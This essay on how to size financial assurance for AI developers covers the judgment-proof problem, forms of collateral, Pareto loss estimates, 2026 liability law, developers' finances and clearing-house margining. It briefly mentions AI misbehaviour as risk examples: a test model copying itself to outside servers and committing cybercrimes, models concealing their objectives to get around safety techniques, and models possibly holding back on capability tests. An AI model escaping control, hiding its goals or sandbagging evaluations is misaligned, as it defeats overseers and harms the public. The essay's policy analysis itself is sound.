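# Sizing financial assurance for AI developers when harms can arrive suddenly

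## Why AI developers might have to set money aside, and what makes sudden harm different

Financial assurance is money, or a guarantee of money, that a company must have in place before any harm occurs, so that victims are paid even if the company fails. Governments and markets already require it in several industries. Mining companies post bonds to cover the cost of restoring land, nuclear operators must carry insurance, and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, collect collateral from their members. A similar requirement could apply to AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. The rule would have to define the harm for which the assurance pays, called the covered event, and set the amount of assurance required.

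Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, which a court settles after the harm occurs. Financial assurance determines whether there is money to collect once the court has ruled. Setting the amount of assurance is fairly easy when losses build up slowly, because a regulator can ask for more money as they grow. It is much harder when the whole loss may arrive in a day.

### The judgment-proof problem

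The economic case for assurance starts with *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), in which Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Even a wealthy party can be judgment-proof if it can cause more harm than it can pay for.

If a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that causes $50 billion of harm, a court can order it to pay the full amount but can collect only $5 billion. A $50 billion accident therefore costs the developer the same as a $5 billion one, so it takes only as much care as it would to avoid the smaller accident.

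Let *x* be what the developer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *h* the harm and *y* the developer's assets. The cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, but the cost to the developer is *x + p(x)y* whenever *y* is smaller than *h*. The cost to society is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The developer stops spending earlier, when one more dollar of care saves it one dollar in expected payments. If its assets are a tenth of the harm, another dollar of care at that point would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

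Suppose a precaution costs $80 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. It saves society $500 million a year in expected harm but saves the developer only $50 million in expected payments, so the developer declines it. Shavell's second effect concerns whether to run the risk at all. At a 2% chance, the model imposes $1 billion a year in expected harm on other people, but its developer expects to pay only $100 million, so a model that earns $300 million a year looks worth releasing.

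A developer's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a judgment-proof party a stronger incentive to take care, because due care removes its liability altogether instead of making it a little less likely. If due care includes the $80 million precaution, a developer under a negligence rule will buy it, because doing so eliminates its entire $100 million of expected payments. A drawback of strict liability for AI is therefore that a developer's lack of assets weakens its incentives more. But a negligence rule requires courts to know what due care for a frontier model would be, and it leaves victims of a careful developer uncompensated.

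Voluntary insurance does not close the gap. If the $50 billion loss has a 2% chance of happening each year, full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion a year, and $900 million of that would pay for losses the developer would never have borne. In Shavell's model, a firm indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a firm that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed some critical level. That is the usual argument for making cover compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that premiums that reflect risk make firms pay for expected losses in advance and over time. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, adds that for firms with considerable assets the problem arises only with large catastrophes. How far it applies to a given developer therefore depends on the size of the loss as much as on the size of the firm.

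### Compensation and deterrence

Financial assurance has two aims, which people often confuse. One is compensation, so that victims get their money, and the other is deterrence, so that the developer has enough at stake to take proper care and to forgo some projects.

A government fund holding $50 billion would compensate every victim in the example but would not change the developer's behavior. A heavy fine would penalize the developer, but the money would go to the treasury instead of the victims. Shavell therefore treats compensating victims and influencing the developer's behavior as separate problems, and observes that insurance bought by victims, or a public fund, can solve the first without affecting the second.

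Compulsory liability insurance may serve both aims, depending on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives an example. Someone with $100,000 and no insurance gains $100 by cutting the chance of a ruinous accident by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover, from an insurer that observes care and prices it, the same effort lowers the premium by $500. If the insurer cannot observe care, cover weakens the incentive. If the law also requires full cover, the customer in the 1986 model takes no care, although victims are compensated in full. It is at best uncertain whether insurers can currently tell a careful AI training and testing program from a careless one.

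Shavell compares insurance with a minimum asset requirement, which bars anyone without a certain amount of wealth from engaging in the activity. The requirement keeps the injurer's own money at risk, so it does not weaken the incentive to take care. However, it excludes parties who could pay for the *expected* harm but not for the worst case. Because of that trade-off, the best requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm. Compensation alone would require the full $50 billion to be available, so compensating victims and encouraging care can call for different amounts as well as different instruments.

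This result may not carry over directly to firms, because Shavell's injurers are individuals with fixed wealth. Firms can raise capital or borrow against future profits, which weakens the worry about exclusion, and Shavell accepts that full compulsory cover would then be desirable if insurers could observe care. Shavell finds the case for such requirements weak where the victims are customers, because customers who understand a product's risk can refuse to buy it or insist on a lower price. The case is stronger where the victims are outsiders who never dealt with the firm.

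Shavell doubts that compensation is the better justification. A survey of the American tort system found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. But that average includes many routine disputes, and a fund with a clearly defined covered event might pay out more cheaply. In a $50 billion disaster, the realistic alternative for many victims is to join the other creditors of a bankrupt company.

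### The forms assurance can take

Eight forms of financial assurance cover most of what a regulator could ask for. They differ in who bears the loss and in whether anyone sets money aside before the accident.

| Form | How it works | Who bears the loss | Does the money exist before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash collateral | The developer hands cash or safe securities to the regulator or another beneficiary | The developer | Yes |
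| Escrow | The developer pays a third party, which releases the money only on stated conditions | The developer | Yes |
| Surety bond | A surety company promises to pay if the developer does not, then seeks repayment | The developer, or the surety if the developer is insolvent | Only as part of the surety's general capital |
| Letter of credit | A bank promises to pay on presentation of stated documents, then seeks repayment | The developer, or the bank if the developer is insolvent | Only as part of the bank's general funds |
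| Insurance | An insurer takes on losses up to a limit in return for a premium | The insurer, above any deductible | Partly, in reserves and capital that also back other policies |
| Parent guarantee | A parent company promises to pay its subsidiary's debts | The parent | No |
| Self-bonding | The developer gives its own promise after passing a test of financial strength | The developer while solvent, then victims or the public | No |
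| Pool | Several firms agree to cover one another | All the members | Yes for contributions paid in advance, no for those due after an accident |

An assurance bond, as used for environmental risks, is a deposit or guarantee that a company forfeits if harm occurs and gets back once the risk has passed. The company could back it with cash, an escrow account, a surety bond or a letter of credit.

A surety bond and an insurance policy can look identical to a victim, since a financial company pays in both cases, but they affect the developer differently. The surety seeks repayment from the developer, so the developer bears the loss, up to the value of its assets. An insurer normally has no such claim and relies on premiums and policy conditions to keep the developer careful.

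Self-bonding is the weakest form of financial assurance because it adds nothing to the assets a court could already reach. It relies on a judgment that the developer will still be rich when it has to pay. Pools vary more than any other form. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI companies, a mutual insurer that would also enforce standards and review its members' incidents. The money such a pool has when an accident happens depends on how much its members have already paid in.

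### Gradual losses and jumps

A gradual loss builds up through smaller losses that people can see. Trout's example of a small, frequent AI harm is a model that reproduces a third party's copyrighted material. Such claims arrive one after another. If they grow by $1 billion a quarter, a regulator can require the developer to set aside another $1 billion each quarter, and will find out if the developer can't raise the money while the debt is still small.

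A jump is a large loss that arrives all at once, without smaller losses beforehand that would leave time to collect more money. In another of Trout's examples, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) similarly distinguishes abrupt catastrophic AI harms, such as cyberattacks or military systems that escalate a conflict, from slower ones that spread through culture, information or the environment.

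For assurance, the timing of a loss depends on when whoever holds the collateral can see it. Trout also describes an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns. Such a bug might go unnoticed for months. Nobody would call for more collateral during that time, so the fund would face a sudden loss even though its cause was old.

Gap risk is the risk that a loss will exceed the collateral before its holder can demand more. Suppose a regulator holds $5 billion of a developer's cash and reviews the amount every quarter. A $50 billion loss between two reviews leaves a gap of $45 billion. The regulator can then demand the difference, but it would be another creditor of a company that cannot pay. More frequent reviews help only if some sign of trouble appears before the loss.

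Wrong-way risk is the risk that the same event that raises what a party owes also reduces its ability to pay. An AI developer could easily face this risk, because most of its value may lie in expected future sales of its models, and a disaster caused by one of those models could drive away customers, cut off new funding and lead a government to halt the product. If the accident cuts the value of the developer with $5 billion in the earlier example to $1 billion, victims collect $1 billion instead of $5 billion. The owners lose everything in either case, so the total penalty they fear hardly changes.

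Cash in escrow largely avoids this problem because its value does not depend on the developer's reputation. Self-bonding is fully exposed to it. A parent guarantee is exposed if the parent's wealth depends on the same models, and a pool is exposed if one incident damages all its members. Gap risk and wrong-way risk can occur separately, but a large AI accident could easily cause both.

### The legal position in December 2026

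No enacted AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union appears to require financial assurance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' frontier laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties may help an insurer or court judge how careful a developer was, but they don't ensure that money is available to pay victims' claims.

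The European Union has concentrated on prevention and on what claimants must prove. Its AI Act sets duties according to a system's risk. Tran recounts that the Union also revised its Product Liability Directive, while a separate AI Liability Directive never passed. Making claims easier to prove helps claimants win judgments, but they still cannot collect from a defendant without funds.

In the United States, the executive branch has turned to liability as an alternative to new rules. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI labs should get no exemption and should be "liable for what they build and generate", as Bracken (2026) reported in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026),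 in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports this warning along with the view of Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. That position does not address a developer that is liable but cannot pay. Without an exemption, the developer would still owe the full amount, but bankruptcy would limit what victims receive.

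It is also unclear how much liability there is to enforce. Eastland found few precedents on whether the developer or the business that deployed a rogue agent pays for the damage it does. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software acting on its own. Stanciuc also cites a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that present law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person would face prosecution.

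Several bills would change this. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The proposed AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer is insolvent, the deployer would stay in the lawsuit. That may give the victim someone else to collect from, but the bill does not require the developer to hold funds.

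Other federal proposals aim at release decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier bills under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The article also reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If insurers can use the auditors' findings, the audits would make it easier to observe how much care developers take, which is the central difficulty in Shavell's analysis.

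The clearest strict-liability text is a model bill of July 2026, written for state legislatures to adopt: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Any one of four outcomes counts as catastrophic:

- the death of 100 or more people
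- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of more than $1 billion in total over twelve months

The deaths and injuries may come from a single event or from one developer's models over twelve months, so the bill covers gradual losses as well as sudden ones. The thresholds trigger liability but do not cap it. The bill applies to a developer that controls a frontier model and has conducted a training run above a proposed 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used. Companies that only deploy or resell the model are exempt from liability under the bill. All the developers in a model's chain of development are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. This offers some protection if one developer is insolvent, but only if another developer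 helped develop the model.

In a one-page case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argued that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms. The bill does not require insurance, a bond or a deposit, and one clause could even obstruct an insurance requirement. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify the developer for liability under the act, which, read literally, includes a liability insurance policy. This effect is probably unintended, since the drafters' stated concern is with business customers, but a state that wanted both strict liability and compulsory insurance would do well to add an exception.

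Critics also object to strict liability on other grounds. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, says it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

Legislators could not avoid these disputes by requiring insurance first and leaving liability for later. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a company which does not expect to be liable has no reason to insure against harm to others. A state mandate would not fix this, because premiums would depend on what insurers expect to pay out, and that amount has little to do with the danger where the law leaves a harm uncompensated. The same problem applies to a bond or an escrow account that pays only on a court judgment. A legislature could instead define an event that releases the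 money without a finding of fault, though that would itself be a form of strict liability, up to the amount of the deposit.

Weil and Arnold also reject a tax on AI risk, arguing that nobody can feasibly measure the risk in advance. Financial assurance has part of the same problem, since a regulator must choose an amount before any harm has happened. But setting a deposit requires only an estimate of how large the loss could be, while setting an insurance premium also requires an estimate of its probability.

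## Setting the size of loss to be covered

A regulator can work out how much assurance a developer needs in four steps:

1. Define the covered event.
2. Estimate its frequency (how often it might happen) and its severity (how much it might cost when it does).
3. Choose a target, which is the largest loss that victims should be able to collect in full.
4. Subtract what victims could still collect from the developer after a loss of that size.

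The last step can be written as a formula:

*assurance = target loss − assets recoverable after that loss, with a minimum of zero*

Suppose the target is $50 billion and the developer has $60 billion today, but an accident of that size would leave only $10 billion available to compensate victims. The developer then needs $40 billion of assurance. A regulator who subtracted today's $60 billion from the target would overlook this wrong-way risk and require no assurance.

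### Defining the covered event

The definition has to state which harms count, how the developer's model must have contributed to them, and when separate losses make up one event. The way losses are grouped can greatly change how much is paid. Trout gives an example from ordinary insurance. A technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach, and its customers file 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total because all the suits come from one error. Now suppose a developer's assurance covers only events with losses of at least $1 billion, and its AI coding agent puts the same flaw into the software of 1,000 companies, each of which loses $10 million. This is a single $10 billion event if the definition groups losses by cause, but if it counts each company separately, every loss is far below the threshold and the assurance pays nothing.

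The trigger that releases the money also affects which losses the regulator should count. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, compares three triggers. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, pays quickly but may be a poor sign of real harm. A threshold for losses across the whole industry avoids arguments over whose model was at fault, but it weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. If the trigger is a court award, the regulator should estimate the damages that courts would grant, which may be far less than the cost to society. For example, a business that loses a week's trade because of someone else's power failure often has no claim.

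The definition can leave out human extinction. Trout observes that nobody can sell insurance against it, and no one would be left to compensate from a deposit. Precautions against smaller catastrophes may still make extinction less likely where the two share causes.

### A worked example

Suppose that one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a covered event that costs at least $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in the ARCH model bill. The 1% is illustrative.

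Severity follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses that are usually near the minimum but occasionally many times larger. If *x* is a loss in billions of dollars, the chance that an event costs more than *x* is *x*^(−*α*), where *α* is the tail exponent. A lower exponent makes extreme losses more likely. The chance of a loss above *x* in any one year is therefore

*0.01 × x^(−α)*

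Setting this equal to a chosen annual probability *q* and solving for *x* gives

*x = (0.01 / q)^(1/α)*

For a 0.1% annual probability, 0.01/*q* is 10. With an exponent of 1.1, the loss is 10^(1/1.1), or about $8.1 billion. With an exponent of 1.5, it is about $4.6 billion.

| Measure of loss | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $110 million | $30 million |
| Mean loss per event | $11 billion | $3 billion |
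| Loss exceeded with 0.1% annual probability | $8.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Loss exceeded with 0.01% annual probability | $66 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of years | $89 billion | $14 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 0.01% of years | $724 billion | $65 billion |

The mean loss per event is *α*/(*α* − 1) billion dollars, and the expected annual loss is 1% of that. The mean grows without limit as the exponent *α* falls toward 1, and it is infinite at 1 or below unless the regulator sets a maximum loss.

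Suppose an insurance policy pays up to $20 billion per event. It would cover about 96% of events in full with an exponent of 1.1, and about 99% with an exponent of 1.5. But the share of the mean loss above the limit is 20^(1−*α*)/*α*, or about 67% with an exponent of 1.1 and 15% with an exponent of 1.5. A policy can therefore cover nearly every event in full and still leave most of the expected loss uncovered, because a few enormous events account for so much of it.

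The 0.01% loss also depends on the estimated frequency. Doubling the annual chance from 1% to 2% raises that loss from $66 billion to about $124 billion with an exponent of 1.1, and from $21.5 billion to about $34 billion with an exponent of 1.5.

### Choosing a target

Expected loss is the natural basis for an annual premium but a poor one for a deposit. In the example, expected loss is $110 million, and a deposit of that size would pay for only about a tenth of the smallest covered event. If the developer added $110 million every year, it would need a century to build up the mean loss from one event, and the event could come in the first year.

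**A quantile** standard requires coverage up to the loss that a developer has a stated annual probability of exceeding. Setting that probability is a political choice about how often victims may go partly unpaid. Under a 0.01% standard, this would happen to one developer's victims about once in 10,000 years. With five such developers, it would happen about once in 2,000 years, so a legislature should decide what it will accept from the whole industry before setting a standard for each firm. It should also be cautious about borrowing a standard from another field. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold capital for a loss expected once in 200 years. In the example, that standard gives less than $2 billion, because the covered event happens only once a century.

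A quantile also doesn't measure how far losses run beyond it. This makes it fairly stable when the exponent is uncertain. At 0.1%, the higher figure in the table is less than twice the lower one. But two developers can have the same quantile and very different worst cases.

**Expected shortfall** is the average loss in the years when losses exceed the quantile, and is shown in the last two rows of the table. It reflects the size of those extreme losses, which the quantile does not measure, but it depends heavily on the part of the curve that people know least about. At 0.1%, moving from one exponent to the other changes it more than sixfold, and with an exponent of 1 or below it is infinite.

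A regulator can base the amount on the worst credible case. It describes a disaster, estimates the cost and requires that amount, without having to estimate the probability. This suits harm that arrives suddenly, since the regulator has only one chance to collect. The difficulty is deciding which disasters are credible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) offers two reference points, Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure might do damage on the first scale, and an engineered virus might do it on the second. Requiring a $16 trillion deposit would amount to banning frontier development, and a legislature that wants a ban should debate it openly instead of enacting it through a bonding rule.

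A regulator could require developers to buy as much cover as insurers will sell. Developers could at least comply, and an insurer with billions at stake would have reason to inspect its customers. Trout puts the upper end of the cover available at $20 billion. The largest single property and casualty policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions, and some companies combine several policies to reach the low tens of billions. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, but that money also backs policies on homes, cars and businesses. By Trout's rough estimate, the limits on all those policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion. Insurers can promise so much more than they hold only because they don't expect every customer to claim at once.

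Even $20 billion may be optimistic for AI. Anthropic's prospectus warns that neither a single insurer nor the whole industry may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also said that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence about the exact limit. Catastrophe bonds would not add much at first. AI Frontiers estimates that they could start at $350 million to $500 million for five laboratories together and might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

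The main objection to this target is that it measures insurers' capital rather than the danger. It also isn't a ceiling on assurance in general, because a rich developer can post its own money.

For a statute, a quantile seems easiest to defend, with a named disaster as a check on whether the result is sensible. In the example, a 0.01% standard gives between $21.5 billion and $66 billion. Choosing the higher figure would require the developer to hold an extra $44.5 billion in cash, which would cost about $2.2 billion a year if its capital costs five percentage points more than safe securities earn. Even with an exponent of 1.1, the expected payment to victims from that extra layer is only about $8 million a year, so compensation alone could hardly justify the expense. The higher figure would be justified only if it gave the developer stronger incentives, if the frequency were much higher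 than 1%, or if the money could be guaranteed more cheaply.

### Why data cannot settle the exponent

The exponent matters a lot, but it is hard to estimate from past accidents. AI Frontiers points out that insurers have no stable record of AI losses. A short record would not help much, because the two curves in the example look almost the same for ordinary events. The median event costs $1.9 billion with an exponent of 1.1 and $1.6 billion with an exponent of 1.5.

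The standard way to estimate the exponent is to express each loss as a multiple of the minimum loss, then divide the number of events by the sum of the natural logarithms of those multiples. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With ten events and a true exponent of 1.1, the standard error is about 0.35, so two standard errors on each side gives a range of 0.4 to 1.8. Telling 1.1 from 1.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 40 events. If five developers each had a 1% chance of an event per year, 40 events would take about 800 years, and the models would have changed greatly in that time.

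Smaller losses are not much of a guide to larger ones. Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully pay, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement exceeds the minimum in the example, but the claims arose from how the company had obtained books for training, so it is of little use in estimating the cost of a cyberattack by a model that has escaped control.

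Scenarios can fill some of the gap. An analyst can estimate the cost of a two-week failure of a regional power grid from the number of customers, the length of the failure and the loss per customer per day, and engineers can dispute each figure. This gives a severity but no probability, though it can still help show that a curve is implausible. In the example, the annual chance of a loss above Katrina's $125 billion is about one in 20,000 with an exponent of 1.1 and one in 140,000 with an exponent of 1.5. A regulator who thinks both figures are far too low should reject both curves or raise the 1% frequency.

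Pandemics are a harder test of the loss curve. Suppose a biosecurity expert puts the annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic as costly as Covid at one in 10,000. If the frequency of covered events stays at 1%, the curve's exponent would have to be about 0.5, which makes the mean loss infinite. One option would be to treat engineered pandemics as a separate risk, too large for private assurance to cover, and fit the curve to the remaining events.

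Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities in a structured way and combining their answers. The best-known AI surveys cover the wrong event for setting the size of a financial assurance requirement. Friedman cites one from 2023 in which the median expert gave a 5% probability that AI causes an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents gave 25% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the probability above 50%. Specialists clearly differ widely, but a regulator cannot use these answers to decide whether to require $20 billion or $60 billion.

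A more useful survey would ask for the annual chance that one developer's model causes a loss above $10 billion, and the chance of a loss above $100 billion. The ratio of the two answers determines the exponent. If the smaller loss is 13 times as likely as the larger one, the exponent is about 1.1, and if it is 32 times as likely, about 1.5. Probably few experts could defend one ratio over the other. A regulator would do better to publish the range of answers than to average them into one number that looks precise.

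Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in the kind of software that controls a power grid. AI Frontiers lists METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute among the organizations that have developed such tests. If a model carries out a previously speculative attack in a laboratory, that is a good reason to raise the attack's estimated frequency. The test does not show how many people would try the attack or how much it would cost if they succeeded.

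A reassuring test result deserves less weight than an alarming one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean that the model was unable to, that the testers did not find the right way to ask, or that the model held back. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result, Nolan reports.

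### Could developers pay $20 billion?

Trout tested whether frontier developers were judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20 billion, the amount that insurers could feasibly cover. This avoided having to guess how bad an accident might be. Using figures mostly from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay. Each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

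Most of the startups' assets, by contrast, were either intangible, such as algorithms and brands, or staff, who could leave for a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Mistral had annualized revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt companies like these. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money if its investors did not panic. OpenAI might do the same, but its backers might instead try to sell, which could force it into bankruptcy.

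Trout considered xAI less exposed because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. But a shareholder does not normally owe a company's debts, so victims could count on Musk's fortune only if he had guaranteed payment or chose to rescue the company. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI has not listed its shares, so outsiders know less about its current finances.

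Anthropic's flotation and a private placement roughly doubled its cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments before the flotation at $122 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company received about $91.6 billion of the proceeds, existing shareholders received the rest, and the private placement raised another $26 billion for the company, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Added to Tully's lower cash figure, the company's new funds bring the total to roughly $240 billion, before subtracting the costs of the offering and whatever the company has spent since it drew up those accounts.

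A company with $240 billion can pay for a $20 billion loss. On paper, it could also pay for a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's, so Friedman's 2025 argument that no AI firm was likely to be able to cover damages of that magnitude is out of date. The argument still holds for a loss of $16 trillion. But nearly all of the $240 billion came from investors. Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would need almost three years to generate $20 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, on revenue of $17 billion.

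Trout concludes from his test that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting developers' decisions. He thinks the race for market share matters more, and guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to carry $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He may be right about their incentives, though a guess about two unusual people is weak evidence. The guess also has no bearing on compensation, because $80 billion in escrow would pay victims whether or not it changed developers' behavior. Trout chose $20 billion because it is the most that insurers might cover, but with an exponent of 1.1, two-thirds of the mean loss lies beyond that amount.

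### Does a trillion-dollar company need assurance?

A developer's high market value does not show that it could pay for every accident worth planning for. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, but that figure reflects what investors would pay one another for its shares, and the company cannot spend it. To turn that value into cash, the company would have to sell new shares, and after an accident the buyers would know that their money was going to victims.

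Investors might still buy shares after an accident. A company can raise the money as long as its business, valued after the accident but before compensation, is worth more than it owes. If Anthropic's value fell by 90%, to $175 billion, it could pay a $50 billion liability by giving new investors about 29% of the company. It would be unable to raise $50 billion only if its value fell by more than 97%. The reply therefore holds for accidents that the business survives.

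Share prices can move sharply without an accident. On that first day, Anthropic's value reached $2.01 trillion shortly before noon, then fell by about $260 billion by the close, ABC News reports. An AI catastrophe would do far more damage. According to AI Frontiers, an event severe enough to trigger its proposed bonds would probably bring down the shares of AI companies generally. Other developers and their backers would then be poorer when Anthropic needed a rescuer.

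A fall of more than 97% would be extraordinary, but the company's contracts make it easier to imagine. Anthropic had $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of other computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Tully counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the original filing, of which about 70%, or $441 billion, could not be cancelled. These contracts supply the computers that earn the company's revenue. If a government halted its models after a disaster, the company would lose that revenue but still owe payments on the contracts. Its shares could then be worth nothing, even with $240 billion in the bank.

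Victims would also have to compete with the suppliers. Suppose Anthropic entered bankruptcy with $200 billion in cash, its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, and victims were owed $50 billion. If these creditors ranked equally, each would receive about 41 cents on the dollar, so victims would collect about $20 billion. The suppliers would probably recover some of their losses by renting the computers to someone else. If that halved their claims, victims would collect about $37 billion.

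Subtracting the $20 billion from the $50 billion target and asking for only $30 billion of assurance would leave victims about $12 billion short. If a surety company guaranteed and paid the $30 billion, victims would have only $20 billion left to claim from the bankrupt company. At 41 cents on the dollar, they would receive about $8 billion of that, bringing their total to about $38 billion.

The "assets recoverable" in the formula must therefore include only money that victims can collect on top of the assurance. A legislature could increase that amount by ranking victims ahead of suppliers and lenders in bankruptcy. Without such a rule, it is safest to subtract nothing for an accident that might end the business, even if the company was worth more than a trillion dollars the day before.

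## How clearing houses revalue collateral, and how jumps defeat it

A regulator could collect collateral from a developer and adjust the amount as the risk changes, rather than fixing it once. Clearing houses have long done this with their members. They revalue members' positions at least once a day, collect money from members whose positions have lost value, and close the positions of any member that fails to pay. This works much better for gradual losses than for jumps.

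### From daily payments to a shared fund

Suppose one trader agrees today to sell nickel to another in three months at a fixed price. Either could default before then. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024) explains that a clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, so that each trader deals only with the clearing house. The clearing house owes one trader exactly what the other owes it, so a change in the nickel price can cost it money only if one of them defaults.

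At least once a day, the clearing house revalues each position at current prices, which is called marking to market. If a rise in the nickel price costs the seller $3 million, the seller pays that amount, called variation margin, and the clearing house passes it to the buyer. This settles losses up to the latest revaluation, so a seller that fails the next morning leaves unpaid only what it has lost since its last payment.

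Initial margin is collateral against losses that arise after a member's last successful collateral call, and the clearing house keeps it instead of passing it on. If the member defaults, the clearing house still owes the traders on the other side, so it loses money if prices keep moving against the member's position before it can sell or hedge that position. The margin period of risk runs from the last successful call to the closing of the position. *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment* (Armenti and Crépey, 2017) calculates this period as the longest possible wait since the last call plus the time needed to close the position. With daily calls and one day to close the position, the period is two days.

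UK law sets a minimum of two business days to close most exchange-traded products, and five for derivatives that firms trade privately with one another. Initial margin must cover losses over that time with at least 99% confidence for the first group and 99.5% for the second. If price changes are independent from day to day and follow a normal distribution, the calculation is short:

*initial margin = z × σ × √T*

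Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the position's daily change in value, *T* is the margin period of risk in days, and *z* is 2.33 for 99% confidence. The formula uses the square root of *T* because losses on some days partly cancel gains on others. A position with a daily volatility of $10 million therefore needs a two-day initial margin of 2.33 × $10 million × 1.41, or about $33 million. In practice, clearing houses use more conservative models. Armenti and Crépey report that since the 2008 financial crisis they have mostly given up the normal distribution and typically use Pareto distributions or past price movements.

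All members of a clearing house pay in advance into a default fund, which covers the remaining losses when a member defaults and its own collateral falls short. To size the fund, the clearing house runs stress tests in which it assumes extreme price movements, works out what each member would lose, and subtracts that member's initial margin.

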